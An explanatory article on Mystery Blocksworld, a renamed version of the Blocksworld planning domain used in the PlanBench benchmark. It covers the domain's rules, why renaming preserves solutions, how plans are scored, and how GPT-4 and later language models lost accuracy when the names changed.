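# Mystery Blocksworld: testing language models on planning problems with changed names

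## What changes and what stays the same when a planning problem is renamed

Mystery Blocksworld is a renamed version of Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. In Blocksworld, one hand moves blocks, one at a time, into required stacks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps all the rules but changes the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on the table" becomes "planet". *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from Arizona State University for testing large language models, includes 600 problems in each version.

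A solver that works from the stated rules should do equally well on the ordinary and renamed versions of a problem, so a fall in accuracy shows how much a language model depends on familiar words. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and 1 of the renamed ones when the prompt contained no worked example. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 317 of the renamed problems. By 2026 the best models lost little accuracy when the names changed. In the 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 much harder planning problems under ordinary names and 231 under random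 ones.

### The rules of Blocksworld

A Blocksworld problem has a table, a few blocks and a single hand. Five relations describe any arrangement. A block can be on another block or on the table, and it is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can be holding a block or empty. Filling in a relation with particular blocks gives a fact, such as "a is on b". A state is the set of all facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false.

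Four actions change the state. Each has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
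| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

"Pick up" and "unstack" differ only in whether the hand takes the block from the table or from another block. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and it need not mention every block. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the given state to the goal without breaking any precondition.

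### The formal definition

Planning researchers write a classical planning problem as a triple P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I is the initial state and G is the goal. The domain contains the general rules, which are the relations and actions. An instance consists of the objects, the initial state and the goal, and one domain can have any number of instances.

Once an action a has particular objects filled in, it comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). The action is legal in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that every precondition is among the facts true in s. Performing it produces the new state

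s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid if each action is legal in the state that the previous ones produced and if the last state sₙ contains the goal, G ⊆ sₙ.

The usual notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. This is the action "pick up" in PDDL:

```
(:action pick-up
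  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))
```

The variable ?x stands for any block, and "not" marks a fact that the action deletes. The file contains no definition of "clear", although an English speaker would take it to mean having nothing on top. The label's only meaning in the file comes from how the four actions use it. For example, stacking a block on y deletes "clear y", and unstacking one from y restores it.

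### One problem, step by step

PlanBench's sample problem has four blocks. Block a is on b, and d is on c. Blocks b and c are on the table. The only goal is for c to be on a.

Block c cannot move yet because d is on top of it. The hand has to put d somewhere else before it can lift c. Block a is already clear, so c can then go directly onto it.

| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
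| 0 | (start) | a on b, d on c; b and c on the table; a and d clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack d from c | a on b; b and c on the table; a and c clear; holding d |
| 2 | put down d | a on b; b, c and d on the table; a, c and d clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up c | a on b; b and d on the table; a and d clear; holding c |
| 4 | stack c on a | a on b, c on a; b and d on the table; c and d clear; hand empty |

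The last row contains the goal, so the plan is valid. No shorter plan works, because any solution has to lift d, let go of it, lift c and place c. The one tempting mistake is to stack d on a at step 2, which is legal but covers the block c has to go on.

### The same problem in Mystery Blocksworld

Mystery Blocksworld replaces nine names and leaves everything else in the PDDL rules as it was.

| Blocksworld | Name in PDDL | Mystery Blocksworld |
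|---|---|---|
| pick up x | pick-up | attack x |
| put down x | put-down | succumb x |
| stack x on y | stack | overcome x from y |
| unstack x from y | unstack | feast x from y |
| x is clear | clear | province x |
| x is on the table | ontable | planet x |
| the hand is empty | handempty | harmony |
| the hand is holding x | holding | pain x |
| x is on y | on | x craves y |

The sample problem now starts with these facts: a craves b, d craves c, planet b, planet c, province a, province d, harmony. The goal is that c craves a. And the plan reads:

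1. feast d from c
2. succumb d
3. attack c
4. overcome c from a

A reader who doesn't know the table can still check this plan by tracking facts as before, but without being able to picture blocks. Feasting d from c requires "d craves c", "province d" and "harmony", which are all in the starting list. The action removes them and adds "pain d" and "province c". Succumbing d requires only "pain d", and the reader can continue in the same way to the fourth step, which adds "c craves a".

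The table describes a pure renaming only if both versions of the prompt are in PDDL. PlanBench also comes in English prose, where the two versions differ in phrasing as well as in names. The ordinary prompt uses everyday sentences about a hand and coloured blocks, and the reader has to work out that unstacking one block clears the block beneath. The Mystery prompt lists each action's preconditions and effects in full, using a fixed formula. In the early results, a gap between two prose scores can therefore reflect the change of style as well as the change of names, although the Mystery prompt is, if anything, more explicit.

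### Why every solution survives

A renaming ρ gives each old name one new name, and no two old names share a new one. Applying ρ to a fact, a state or a plan means replacing every name in it. The claim is that a plan π is valid for a problem P exactly when ρ(π) is valid for ρ(P).

The proof compares the two problems one step at a time, starting from state I in the original and ρ(I) in the renamed problem. Suppose that after some number of steps they are in states s and ρ(s), and let a be the next action. It is legal in the original if pre(a) ⊆ s. Because ρ never merges two different facts, this holds exactly when ρ(pre(a)) ⊆ ρ(s), which is the condition for the renamed action to be legal. The action changes the original state to (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), and the renamed action changes the other state to (ρ(s) \ ρ(del(a))) ∪ ρ(add(a)). The second result is the renaming of the first, so the states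 still correspond after every step. In the final states, G ⊆ sₙ exactly when ρ(G) ⊆ ρ(sₙ), so the original plan reaches its goal exactly when the renamed plan does.

The renaming must be one-to-one because giving two conditions the same name can change which plans are valid. In the sample problem, c is on the table but not clear. If "clear" and "on the table" both became "planet", "planet c" would be true and attacking c would be legal immediately. A two-step plan (attack c, overcome c from a) would then solve the renamed problem, even though it is invalid in the original.

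Renaming preserves the problem's solutions and everything else about its difficulty. The shortest plan has the same length, there are as many valid plans, and the dead ends are in the same places. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replace a growing share of the names in the same problems. They attribute any drop in a model's success to the vocabulary, because the preconditions, effects, goals and shortest plan lengths never change.

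Classical planners show the invariance in practice. A classical planner is a search program that reads the PDDL files, generates states by applying legal actions and stops when a state contains the goal. It normally uses names only to check whether they match, and a one-to-one renaming doesn't change which names match. (A planner that broke ties alphabetically might return a different valid plan, but it would search the same space.) In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the planner Fast Downward solved 600 of 600 problems under ordinary names, under the Mystery names and under random strings, averaging 0.265 seconds per problem each time. Some designers build in this property deliberately. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planning system with a learned component and includes an automatic test that turns a problem and its renamed copy into graphs and checks that the graphs are identical.

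A language model may handle a planning problem differently when its names change, because the model reads names as text and has learned associations with them in training. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple example: in ordinary English, "holding" an object typically follows "picking up" that object. A model can use that regularity to write a sensible next step without consulting the rules. Ordinary English doesn't connect the renamed terms "attack" and "pain c" in quite the way the rules require.

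### Misleading names and random names

Papers usually call renaming "obfuscation", and they use two main kinds. Misleading names are real words with unrelated meanings, such as "attack" for "pick up". Random names are meaningless strings. In the version that Valmeekam's group made in 2024, unstacking is "wio5amhq7814n006" and the relation "on" is "b6e9q4r60gagvdcn". The proof above applies to both kinds, but they test a language model differently, because both remove the help that the original names gave and misleading names also add false hints.

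The misleading names can also affect results for reasons unrelated to planning. Valmeekam and colleagues got no usable output from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld. The log they print shows that the model stopped for safety, with a "medium" probability of dangerous content. Presumably words like "attack" and "pain" triggered the stop. A score of zero for that reason would not measure planning ability, and the group left the model's Mystery scores out of its table.

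Names can also differ in how misleading they are. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty sets of names for Blocksworld. One set uses "release" for picking up, "grasp" for putting down, "separate" for stacking and "combine" for unstacking, so each action has a name that means nearly the opposite. Another uses invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", which look like verbs but have no dictionary meaning.

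Random strings avoid false hints but may cause copying errors, since the model has to reproduce sixteen arbitrary characters every time it mentions an action. The evidence on this is mixed. *Lomekwi* (2026), which tested how language-model agents discover tools, compared three kinds of label in 40 runs each with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" led the model to imagine a fantasy game, random strings were hard for it to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. But in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), which tested models on 35 rule-based games, random strings hurt performance less than dictionary words or placeholders such as "term1" did. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that long, distinctive strings are hard to confuse with one another. The two tests used different tasks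 and models, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to treat any one set of names as neutral.

### How a program scores a plan

PlanBench grades answers automatically. It first extracts the plan from the model's response and, if the plan is in prose, uses templates to translate it into PDDL. If it cannot extract a plan, it counts the response as wrong. Otherwise, a validator called VAL checks the plan by simulating its execution. VAL can also identify the step that failed and the precondition that was not met.

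Debnath and colleagues wrote their own validator, which accepts a plan only if every line is a well-formed action, every action's preconditions hold in the state produced by the earlier actions, and the goal holds at the end. For a renamed problem, the plan must use the renamed action names. The validator then maps them back to the original names and runs the usual checks, which is legitimate because renaming doesn't change which plans are valid.

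A validator accepts any valid plan, including one that differs from the reference solution. Given the sample problem in prose and one worked example, GPT-4 took both stacks apart and then put c on a. Its plan took six steps instead of four and still counted as correct.

On the same problem in PDDL, GPT-4 answered: unstack a from b, put down a, pick up c, stack c on a. Step 3 fails because d is still on c. On the Mystery version in PDDL, it answered: feast a from b, succumb a, attack c, overcome c from a. Under the table of equivalents, this is the same wrong plan, and it fails at the same step for the same reason, a missing "province c". On this one problem, changing the names did not make GPT-4's answer worse.

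### Accuracy retained

The simplest way to express the effect of renaming is to subtract one score from the other. That can mislead when models start from different levels. Suppose model A solves 480 of 600 ordinary problems and 360 renamed ones, so that it falls from 80% to 60%. Model B solves 180 and then 60, a fall from 30% to 10%. Both lose 20 percentage points, but A still solves three problems for every four it solved before, and B solves one for every three. Accuracy retained is the ratio that captures this:

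accuracy retained = accuracy on renamed problems ÷ accuracy on the same or matched problems with ordinary names.

Here it is 75% for A and 33% for B.

The ratio means little when the ordinary score is tiny. A model that solves 6 ordinary problems and 3 renamed ones has retained 50%, but that figure rests on only three problems. It is also noisy when the test set is small. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 600 problems and about 8 with 40, the number that Debnath and colleagues used in their renaming experiment. The ratio is easiest to interpret when both sets contain the same problems under different names. Debnath and colleagues also have a separate Mystery Blocksworld set, which they generated independently, and they warn against treating a comparison between it and their Blocksworld set as a paired test.

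Accuracy retained measures dependence on familiar words only under some further assumptions. The prompts must differ only in names, and the new names must not be much harder to read and copy than the old ones. The renamed problems must also not have been in the training data, which is a concern when the vocabulary has been public for years. The ratio also doesn't show whether a model needed more reasoning to keep its accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on renamed problems than on ordinary ones.

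### Standard language models and reasoning models

That last point applies only to standard language models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which begin their answer at once and produce it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the prompt asks for the plan alone, the model has to output an action such as "unstack d from c" before it has written anything about where the blocks are. A prompt can ask these models to write out intermediate states, but developers did not specially train them to reason at length.

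Developers train reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long stretch of reasoning before their final answer. They do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The number of tokens in this reasoning, called reasoning tokens, varies from problem to problem. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning tokens from users but charged for them. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues described the older models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner, but acknowledged that they had to guess how o1 worked internally.

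The extra text is useful for renamed problems because a model can use it to keep a table of states like the one above and check each precondition against the previous row. The model can also work out that "craves" behaves like "on", translate the problem back into blocks and solve it in that form.

### Three things "memorised" can mean

When a model does worse on renamed problems, people often say it had only memorised Blocksworld. "Memorised" can mean at least three different things, and renaming affects each differently.

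If a model does worse after renaming, it may be relying on what words usually mean. It could do this without having seen any Blocksworld problems in training, because ordinary text about hands, tables and piles of things is enough to make "put down" likely to follow "unstack". PlanBench added the disguised versions to test for this kind of dependence, which renaming tests more directly than any other kind. Random names remove the cue, and misleading names turn it into a hindrance.

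A model may also be recalling an answer. PlanBench's problems are public, so a model may have seen them or close copies during training, which researchers call contamination. Renaming helps against this if the stored answer is tied to the names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) provides some evidence of such a tie in computer code. It reports that models predicting a program's output sometimes fell back on memorised outputs, and that this became much rarer, often vanishing, once the variables had new names. But renamed problems can get into training data too once they are published, so Valmeekam's group generated new random strings before testing o1-preview.

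A model can also solve a renamed problem by recalling a method. One well-known method for Blocksworld always works, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. GPT-4's six-step answer to the sample problem fits it exactly. A solver that knows this method only needs to recognise the domain, and it can do that from the structure of the rules even when all the names have changed. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld this way under random names. A good score on freshly renamed problems is therefore evidence against reliance on word associations or stored answers, but it is compatible with a stored method. Matching an unfamiliar set of rules to a familiar one still takes abstraction, and GPT-4 showed little sign of that ability in 2023. A good score is evidence of that ability,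 but weaker evidence that the model could plan in a domain whose structure it had never met.

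## 1998 to 2023: disguised domains and the failure of GPT-3 and GPT-4

### The original Mystery domain

Planning researchers disguised domains long before they had language models to test. For the first international planning competition, in Pittsburgh in June 1998, the computer scientist Drew McDermott collected problems from the entrants and wrote some of his own. One of his domains, Mystery, was a delivery problem in which vehicles with limited fuel carry cargo from place to place, with the objects and actions renamed. *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, describes the names as "semantically useless". Another domain, Mprime, was also a disguised logistics problem.

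According to Valmeekam and colleagues, McDermott wanted to check that the planners were truly domain-independent. A domain-independent planner gets all its information about a domain from the problem files. A programmer could quietly break that rule, for instance by adding a shortcut for any action named "load-truck", but the shortcut would never apply in Mystery. The disguise presumably also made it harder for people to tune their programs by hand. *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, the official record from ICAPS (the field's main conference), notes that entrants had two or three days with the first round's problems and could make last-minute adjustments.

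Four planners competed in the track that used the basic planning format, in which actions have only preconditions, added facts and deleted facts. Between them, they solved 88 of the 140 first-round problems, and the best, HSP, solved 82. Many of the plans had 30 or 40 steps, and some had more than 100. The totals of solved problems pool Mystery with four other domains, and the contest had no undisguised copy of Mystery, so nobody can calculate from them how much accuracy the planners retained when the domain was disguised. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, claimed only that the event confirmed progress in some subfields and allowed a qualitative comparison of algorithms.

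### How PlanBench was built

The Arizona State group first tested language models on Blocksworld problems with ordinary names. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the PlanBench paper, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 such problems.

In February 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues added renamed problems and credited the idea to McDermott. They disguised Blocksworld rather than his delivery domain because they already had scores for the same models on the ordinary version, a baseline that the 1998 contest lacked. The purpose of the disguise had also changed since 1998, from guarding against knowledge that programmers might have built into a planner to guarding against knowledge that a model might have picked up from text.

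The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A generator from the planning competitions produced them at random, and the group varied how the parts of each goal interact. For example, if the goal is to have a on b and b on c, stacking a on b first is a mistake, because the hand has to take a off before it can move b. The shortest solution to each problem takes 2 to 16 steps, and most take 8 or fewer. The classical planner Fast Downward found optimal plans for the ordinary problems in 0.149 seconds on average.

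A program then wrote the prompts. Each one gives the rules of the domain, then a solved problem if the prompt is one-shot, and finally a starting state and a goal. For the prose prompts, a translator fills in a fixed template for every fact and action, and VAL checks the answers. The group made two renamed versions, one with misleading names and one with random names. In the random version from this period, "pick up" is "1jpkithdyjmlikck".

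Another type of prompt, known as a chain-of-thought prompt, asked the model to work step by step. It included a solved example that gave the state before each action, the reason the action was legal and the resulting state. The model had to answer in the same form.

### The scores

Valmeekam and colleagues ran GPT-4 between March and May 2023, once per problem for each prompt type. They set its temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next token instead of sampling. They also tested four older OpenAI models: GPT-3, two versions trained to follow instructions (Instruct-GPT3 and Instruct-GPT3.5), and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600. A dash means the group reported no result.

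| Model | Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prose, zero-shot | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | prose, one-shot | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | prose, step-by-step | 214 | 54 | – |
| GPT-4 | PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 | – |
| GPT-4 | PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | prose, zero-shot | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | prose, one-shot | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | PDDL, zero-shot | 12 | 0 | – |
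| GPT-3.5 | PDDL, one-shot | 12 | 1 | – |
| Instruct-GPT3.5 | prose, one-shot | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Instruct-GPT3 | prose, one-shot | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | prose, one-shot | 6 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4's zero-shot result is the most extreme. The model retained about 0.5% of its accuracy under misleading names and none under random ones. With one solved example in the prompt, it retained 13% under misleading names and 6% under random ones.

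The PDDL rows are the best evidence that the names mattered, because only the names change there. GPT-4 fell from 106 to 3 without an example and from 75 to 17 with one. The format mattered too, since moving from prose to PDDL while keeping the ordinary names halved GPT-4's zero-shot score, even though the PDDL file states every precondition and effect explicitly. A solver that worked from the rules would have handled either change without difficulty.

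With misleading names, GPT-4 solved 54 of 600 problems using the step-by-step prompt, up from 26 with the one-shot prompt. That difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The group wrote that the step-by-step prompt did not significantly improve on the one-shot prompt, which is fair for ordinary names, where GPT-4 solved 214 problems, up from 206. GPT-4 still failed 91% of the renamed problems, but writing out the states raised its accuracy on them from 13% to 25% of its accuracy with ordinary names.

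GPT-4 solved 12 problems with random names and 26 with misleading ones, the opposite of what we would expect if false hints were the main obstacle. Some of the errors may have come from copying the long random strings. The published prompt with random names also has a flaw, because the relation "on" appears as "4DMF1cMTYXGSP94G" in the rules but in lower case in the problems. A person would ignore the difference, but a language model splits the two spellings into different tokens.

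The older models solved too few problems to give a reliable ratio of renamed to ordinary accuracy. Instruct-GPT3 appears to retain 34% of its accuracy, far more than GPT-4 with the same prompt, but it solved only 14 renamed problems. In February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had reported 7 solved by the same model with the same kind of renaming. GPT-3.5 usually answered that the renamed problem had no solution. The open-source model BLOOM solved 4 of 250 ordinary problems and none of 50 with misleading names.

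### What the wrong answers looked like

The group prints several answers to the sample problem, in which a is on b, d is on c, and the goal is to have c on a. The one-shot prompts for this problem all used the same solved example under different names. In that example, b starts on c and the goal is to have c on b. Everything in the table is in ordinary terms.

| Source | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
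| Solved example in the prompt | unstack b from c, put down b, pick up c, stack c on b | valid for its own problem |
| GPT-3, ordinary names | unstack d from c, put down d, pick up c, stack c on a | valid |
| GPT-4, misleading names | unstack a from b, put down a, pick up d, stack d on a, unstack c from a | fails at step 3 |
| GPT-4, random names | unstack a from b, put down a, pick up d, stack d on c | fails at step 3 |

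All three plans begin with the example's four actions in the same order, and the one under misleading names adds a fifth. GPT-3, which solved only 1% of the ordinary problems, got this one right because the example's sequence happens to fit and it filled in the right blocks. GPT-4 filled in the wrong blocks both times. It tried to pick up d from the table when d was still on c. One problem cannot show how the models worked in general, but imitating the example would produce these answers.

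In its step-by-step answer to this problem under ordinary names, GPT-4 listed every state correctly and reached the goal in six steps, two more than necessary. Under misleading names, it correctly wrote out the current state, in which only b and c were planets. Its first action, "attack object d", was illegal in that state because it requires "planet object d", but GPT-4 listed "planet object d" among the facts that made the action legal.

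The group also graded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more leniently, to find out how far wrong they were. One relaxed test ignored all preconditions, so that any action was legal at any time. Another ignored everything that actions make false. With both relaxations together, a plan a₁, …, aₙ passes if

G ⊆ I ∪ add(a₁) ∪ … ∪ add(aₙ),

that is, if every goal fact was true at the start or some action in the plan adds it. About 39% of the plans failed even this test. Only "stack x on y" adds the fact "x on y", so when the goal is a list of such facts, a plan that fails has left out a stacking move that the goal itself names. These were plans for ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4's trouble with planning was therefore not confined to renamed problems, and its 35% baseline was weak to begin with.

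### Training GPT-3 on Blocksworld

One possible remedy was to train a model on the task. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems that were not in the test set. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, about 20%.

The group took this as a sign that fine-tuning has limited impact, and the tuned model did still fail four problems in five. But untuned GPT-3 had solved 6 problems, so fine-tuning multiplied its score by twenty and took it well past every model in the table except GPT-4. The group tested the tuned model only with ordinary names, so it is unclear whether it had learned the rules of Blocksworld or only which English commands tend to follow one another in Blocksworld solutions. A test with changed names would have helped to distinguish the two.

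### GPT-4's plans as drafts

An invalid plan can still be useful if it is nearly right. To measure this, the group gave GPT-4's one-shot plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft plan and repairs its flaws one by one until the plan is valid. They compared the number of search steps LPG took when it started from GPT-4's plan, from an empty plan, and from a random plan as long as GPT-4's.

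| Draft given to LPG | Search steps, ordinary names | Search steps, misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plan | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Random plan | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4's plan | 8.9 | 16.1 |

LPG needed the same average number of steps under both sets of names when it started from an empty draft, as a classical planner should. Starting from GPT-4's drafts nearly halved that number under ordinary names. Under misleading names, LPG needed slightly more steps with GPT-4's drafts than with an empty draft, but fewer than with drafts of random actions.

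Part of the saving comes from drafts that were already valid and needed no repair. GPT-4 had solved 206 of the ordinary problems. If those took LPG no search, the other 394 took about 13.6 search steps on average, much closer to the 15.8 for an empty plan. GPT-4's failed plans therefore helped somewhat, but probably less than the headline figure suggests. Starting from the drafts also led to longer finished plans, which averaged 10.8 steps, against 8.5 when LPG started from an empty plan.

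### Letting GPT-4 try again

The group also let GPT-4 revise its plans using outside feedback. They took 50 problems it had failed in each domain, ran its plan for each through VAL, and told it which action was illegal and which precondition was missing. GPT-4 then wrote a new plan, and the process repeated for up to 15 rounds of feedback.

Under ordinary names, GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50 problems (82%), after an average of 3.7 rounds. Under misleading names it solved 5 (10%), after an average of 7 rounds. In Logistics, a third domain, which uses ordinary names and involves delivering packages by truck and plane, it solved 35 (70%).

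If these samples were typical of all the failures, telling GPT-4 exactly which rule it had broken would have raised its total from 206 to about 530 of the 600 ordinary problems, and from 26 to about 80 of the renamed ones. It would then have kept roughly 16% of its accuracy when the names changed, hardly more than the 13% it kept without feedback.

In the renamed example that the group prints, GPT-4 came close. Its sixth plan had eight steps, of which seven were legal:

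1. feast a from b
2. succumb a
3. attack b
4. overcome b from a
5. feast d from c
6. succumb d
7. attack c
8. overcome c from a

The last step fails because step 4 put b on a. Deleting steps 3 and 4 would have made the plan valid. VAL reported that "province object a" was missing, and GPT-4 replied that the goal was impossible, repeating this until its rounds ran out. By then there was no illegal action for VAL to report, only the unmet goal.

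However, the prompt printed for the renamed example in this part of the experiment misstates one of the rules. When one object overcomes another, it should become a "province" again, which is the equivalent of a newly stacked block being clear. The prompt says "pain" instead of "province", and two lines later it lists "pain" among the facts that become false. Under these rules, a block could never go on top of one that had just been stacked, so many taller towers would seem impossible to a model following the prompt. VAL used the correct rules, so if all 50 renamed problems came with the faulty text, the 10% is too low by some unknown amount. The prompt printed for the main experiment states the rule correctly, so this mistake does not explain the fall from 210 to 1.

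### How people did

To check that the ordinary problems were easy for people, the group recruited 50 participants online and gave each one a random problem from the test set. Participants first read the same description of the domain that the models were given and practised on an example. They could use pen and paper and earned a bonus for a valid plan. Of the 50, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. All 11 invalid plans contained an illegal action.

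In a second study, a similar share of people working alone found a valid plan (39 of 49, or 80%). Another 48 people received GPT-4's plan as a suggestion, and 33 of them succeeded (69%). The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

All these participants worked with blocks and ordinary names, so the 78% is a baseline for Blocksworld and not for Mystery Blocksworld. People did about twice as well as GPT-4 on the ordinary problems, but they might well do worse too if the names were changed and they could no longer picture the blocks.

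### The conclusion the group drew

Valmeekam and colleagues had reasons to think that the models were imitating even before GPT-4 arrived. In their 2022 tests, they showed GPT-3 a problem with its solution, then gave it the same problem with only the order of the goal facts changed. GPT-3 only had to repeat the plan, and it succeeded in 387 of 500 cases. When they changed the goal from a partial list of facts to a complete one, the same plan was still correct, but GPT-3 succeeded in 110. In the printed example of that task, GPT-3 copied the four correct steps and then added four more, the first of which tried to unstack a block from one that it wasn't on.

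The group also took problems that Instruct-GPT3 had solved and replaced the worked example in the prompt with a different one. The rules, starting state and goal stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply. A model that worked from the rules would have had little need for the example. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model relied mainly on pattern matching and had not formed an internal model of the domain from the prompt.

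They also argued that the usual measures of planning difficulty do not apply to a language model, because it predicts the next token in the same way whether a problem is easy or hard. They based this on how GPT-4's successes were spread across plan lengths. Their earlier results fit this argument less well, since neither GPT-3 nor Instruct-GPT3 solved a single problem with five blocks, and neither produced a correct plan of more than eight steps. A model can match patterns and still do worse on longer problems, because a longer plan has more steps where it can make a mistake.

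The renaming results made the group more confident that language models were not reasoning about the problems. In February 2023, with scores only for GPT-3, Instruct-GPT3 and BLOOM, they wrote that language models "might not be reasoning at an abstract level" and might be relying on the meanings of the names. Those models had solved so few ordinary problems that renaming could barely lower their scores. GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the ordinary names but only one after the names were changed. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that reasoning should survive a change of names. Since GPT-4's performance did not, they concluded that whatever success the models had at planning was "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

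## Early 2024: what the failure was taken to mean

### Newer models on the same problems

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original names and 1 with the changed names. Valmeekam and colleagues kept testing newer models on the same 600 problems, and by September 2024 they had results for ten standard models from four companies. The table shows how many problems each model solved with the prose prompts. The renamed problems use the misleading names.

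| Model | Ordinary, zero-shot | Ordinary, one-shot | Renamed, zero-shot | Renamed, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | – | – |
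| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 |

Without an example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved about 63% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55% and none, and GPT-4o solved 36% and none. No model reached 5% on the renamed problems with either prompt. (GPT-4 had managed 9% in 2023 with the step-by-step prompt, which is not part of this comparison.)

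Newer models improved mainly on problems described in terms of blocks. Between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the best zero-shot score on these ordinary problems rose by almost 80%, while the best score on renamed problems went from 1 to 5. With an example in the prompt, no newer model beat GPT-4's score of 26 on renamed problems. A model's score on ordinary problems was also a poor predictor of its score on renamed ones. With one example, Claude 3 Opus solved 289 ordinary problems and 8 renamed ones, while Llama 3 70B solved 76 and 15.

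The worked example lowered the scores of eight of the ten models on the ordinary version (Llama 3 70B fell from 205 to 76), but it raised the renamed score of every model that solved any renamed problems. The renamed scores may have risen because the example gave models that couldn't work out a plan something to copy, as GPT-4 seemed to do in 2023, and a copied plan is sometimes valid by chance. If so, the zero-shot scores are a better measure of what the models could do with the rules alone.

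### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, explained these failures by arguing that language models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns stored records exactly, but a language model, he says, rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, using patterns from its training text. This means that it may fail to reproduce an answer it has seen, but also that it can produce text nobody has written before. He compares this process to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking, and says that planning needs System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

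Kambhampati accepts that retrieval can produce correct answers, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model has reasoned. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have revealed something about the candidate's reasoning. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. A language model trained on a good part of the web may likewise have already seen the answers to the questions it is tested on.

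Kambhampati considered two explanations for GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on ordinary Blocksworld. Either GPT-4 had begun to plan, or it was retrieving from a larger body of text. Changing the names should make retrieval less effective but not affect planning, just as it doesn't affect classical planners. GPT-4's score collapsed when the names were changed, and Kambhampati concluded that its score on ordinary Blocksworld had come from retrieval.

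The renaming test is very important to this argument because Kambhampati discounts most other evidence that a model can plan. If fine-tuning raises a model's score, he says, it has only turned planning into a memory task. A person who helps the model through several attempts may be unintentionally steering it towards the answer. When his group asked models to check their own plans, the results got worse, because the models passed bad plans and rejected good ones. He does think language models are useful for proposing plans, as long as an external program checks them.

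He also says that a planner needs both knowledge of what the actions do and the ability to assemble them into a sequence that works. A model with only the knowledge can write a convincing plan for a wedding, because nobody will execute the text step by step. Mystery Blocksworld is a good test of assembly because the prompt supplies all the knowledge.

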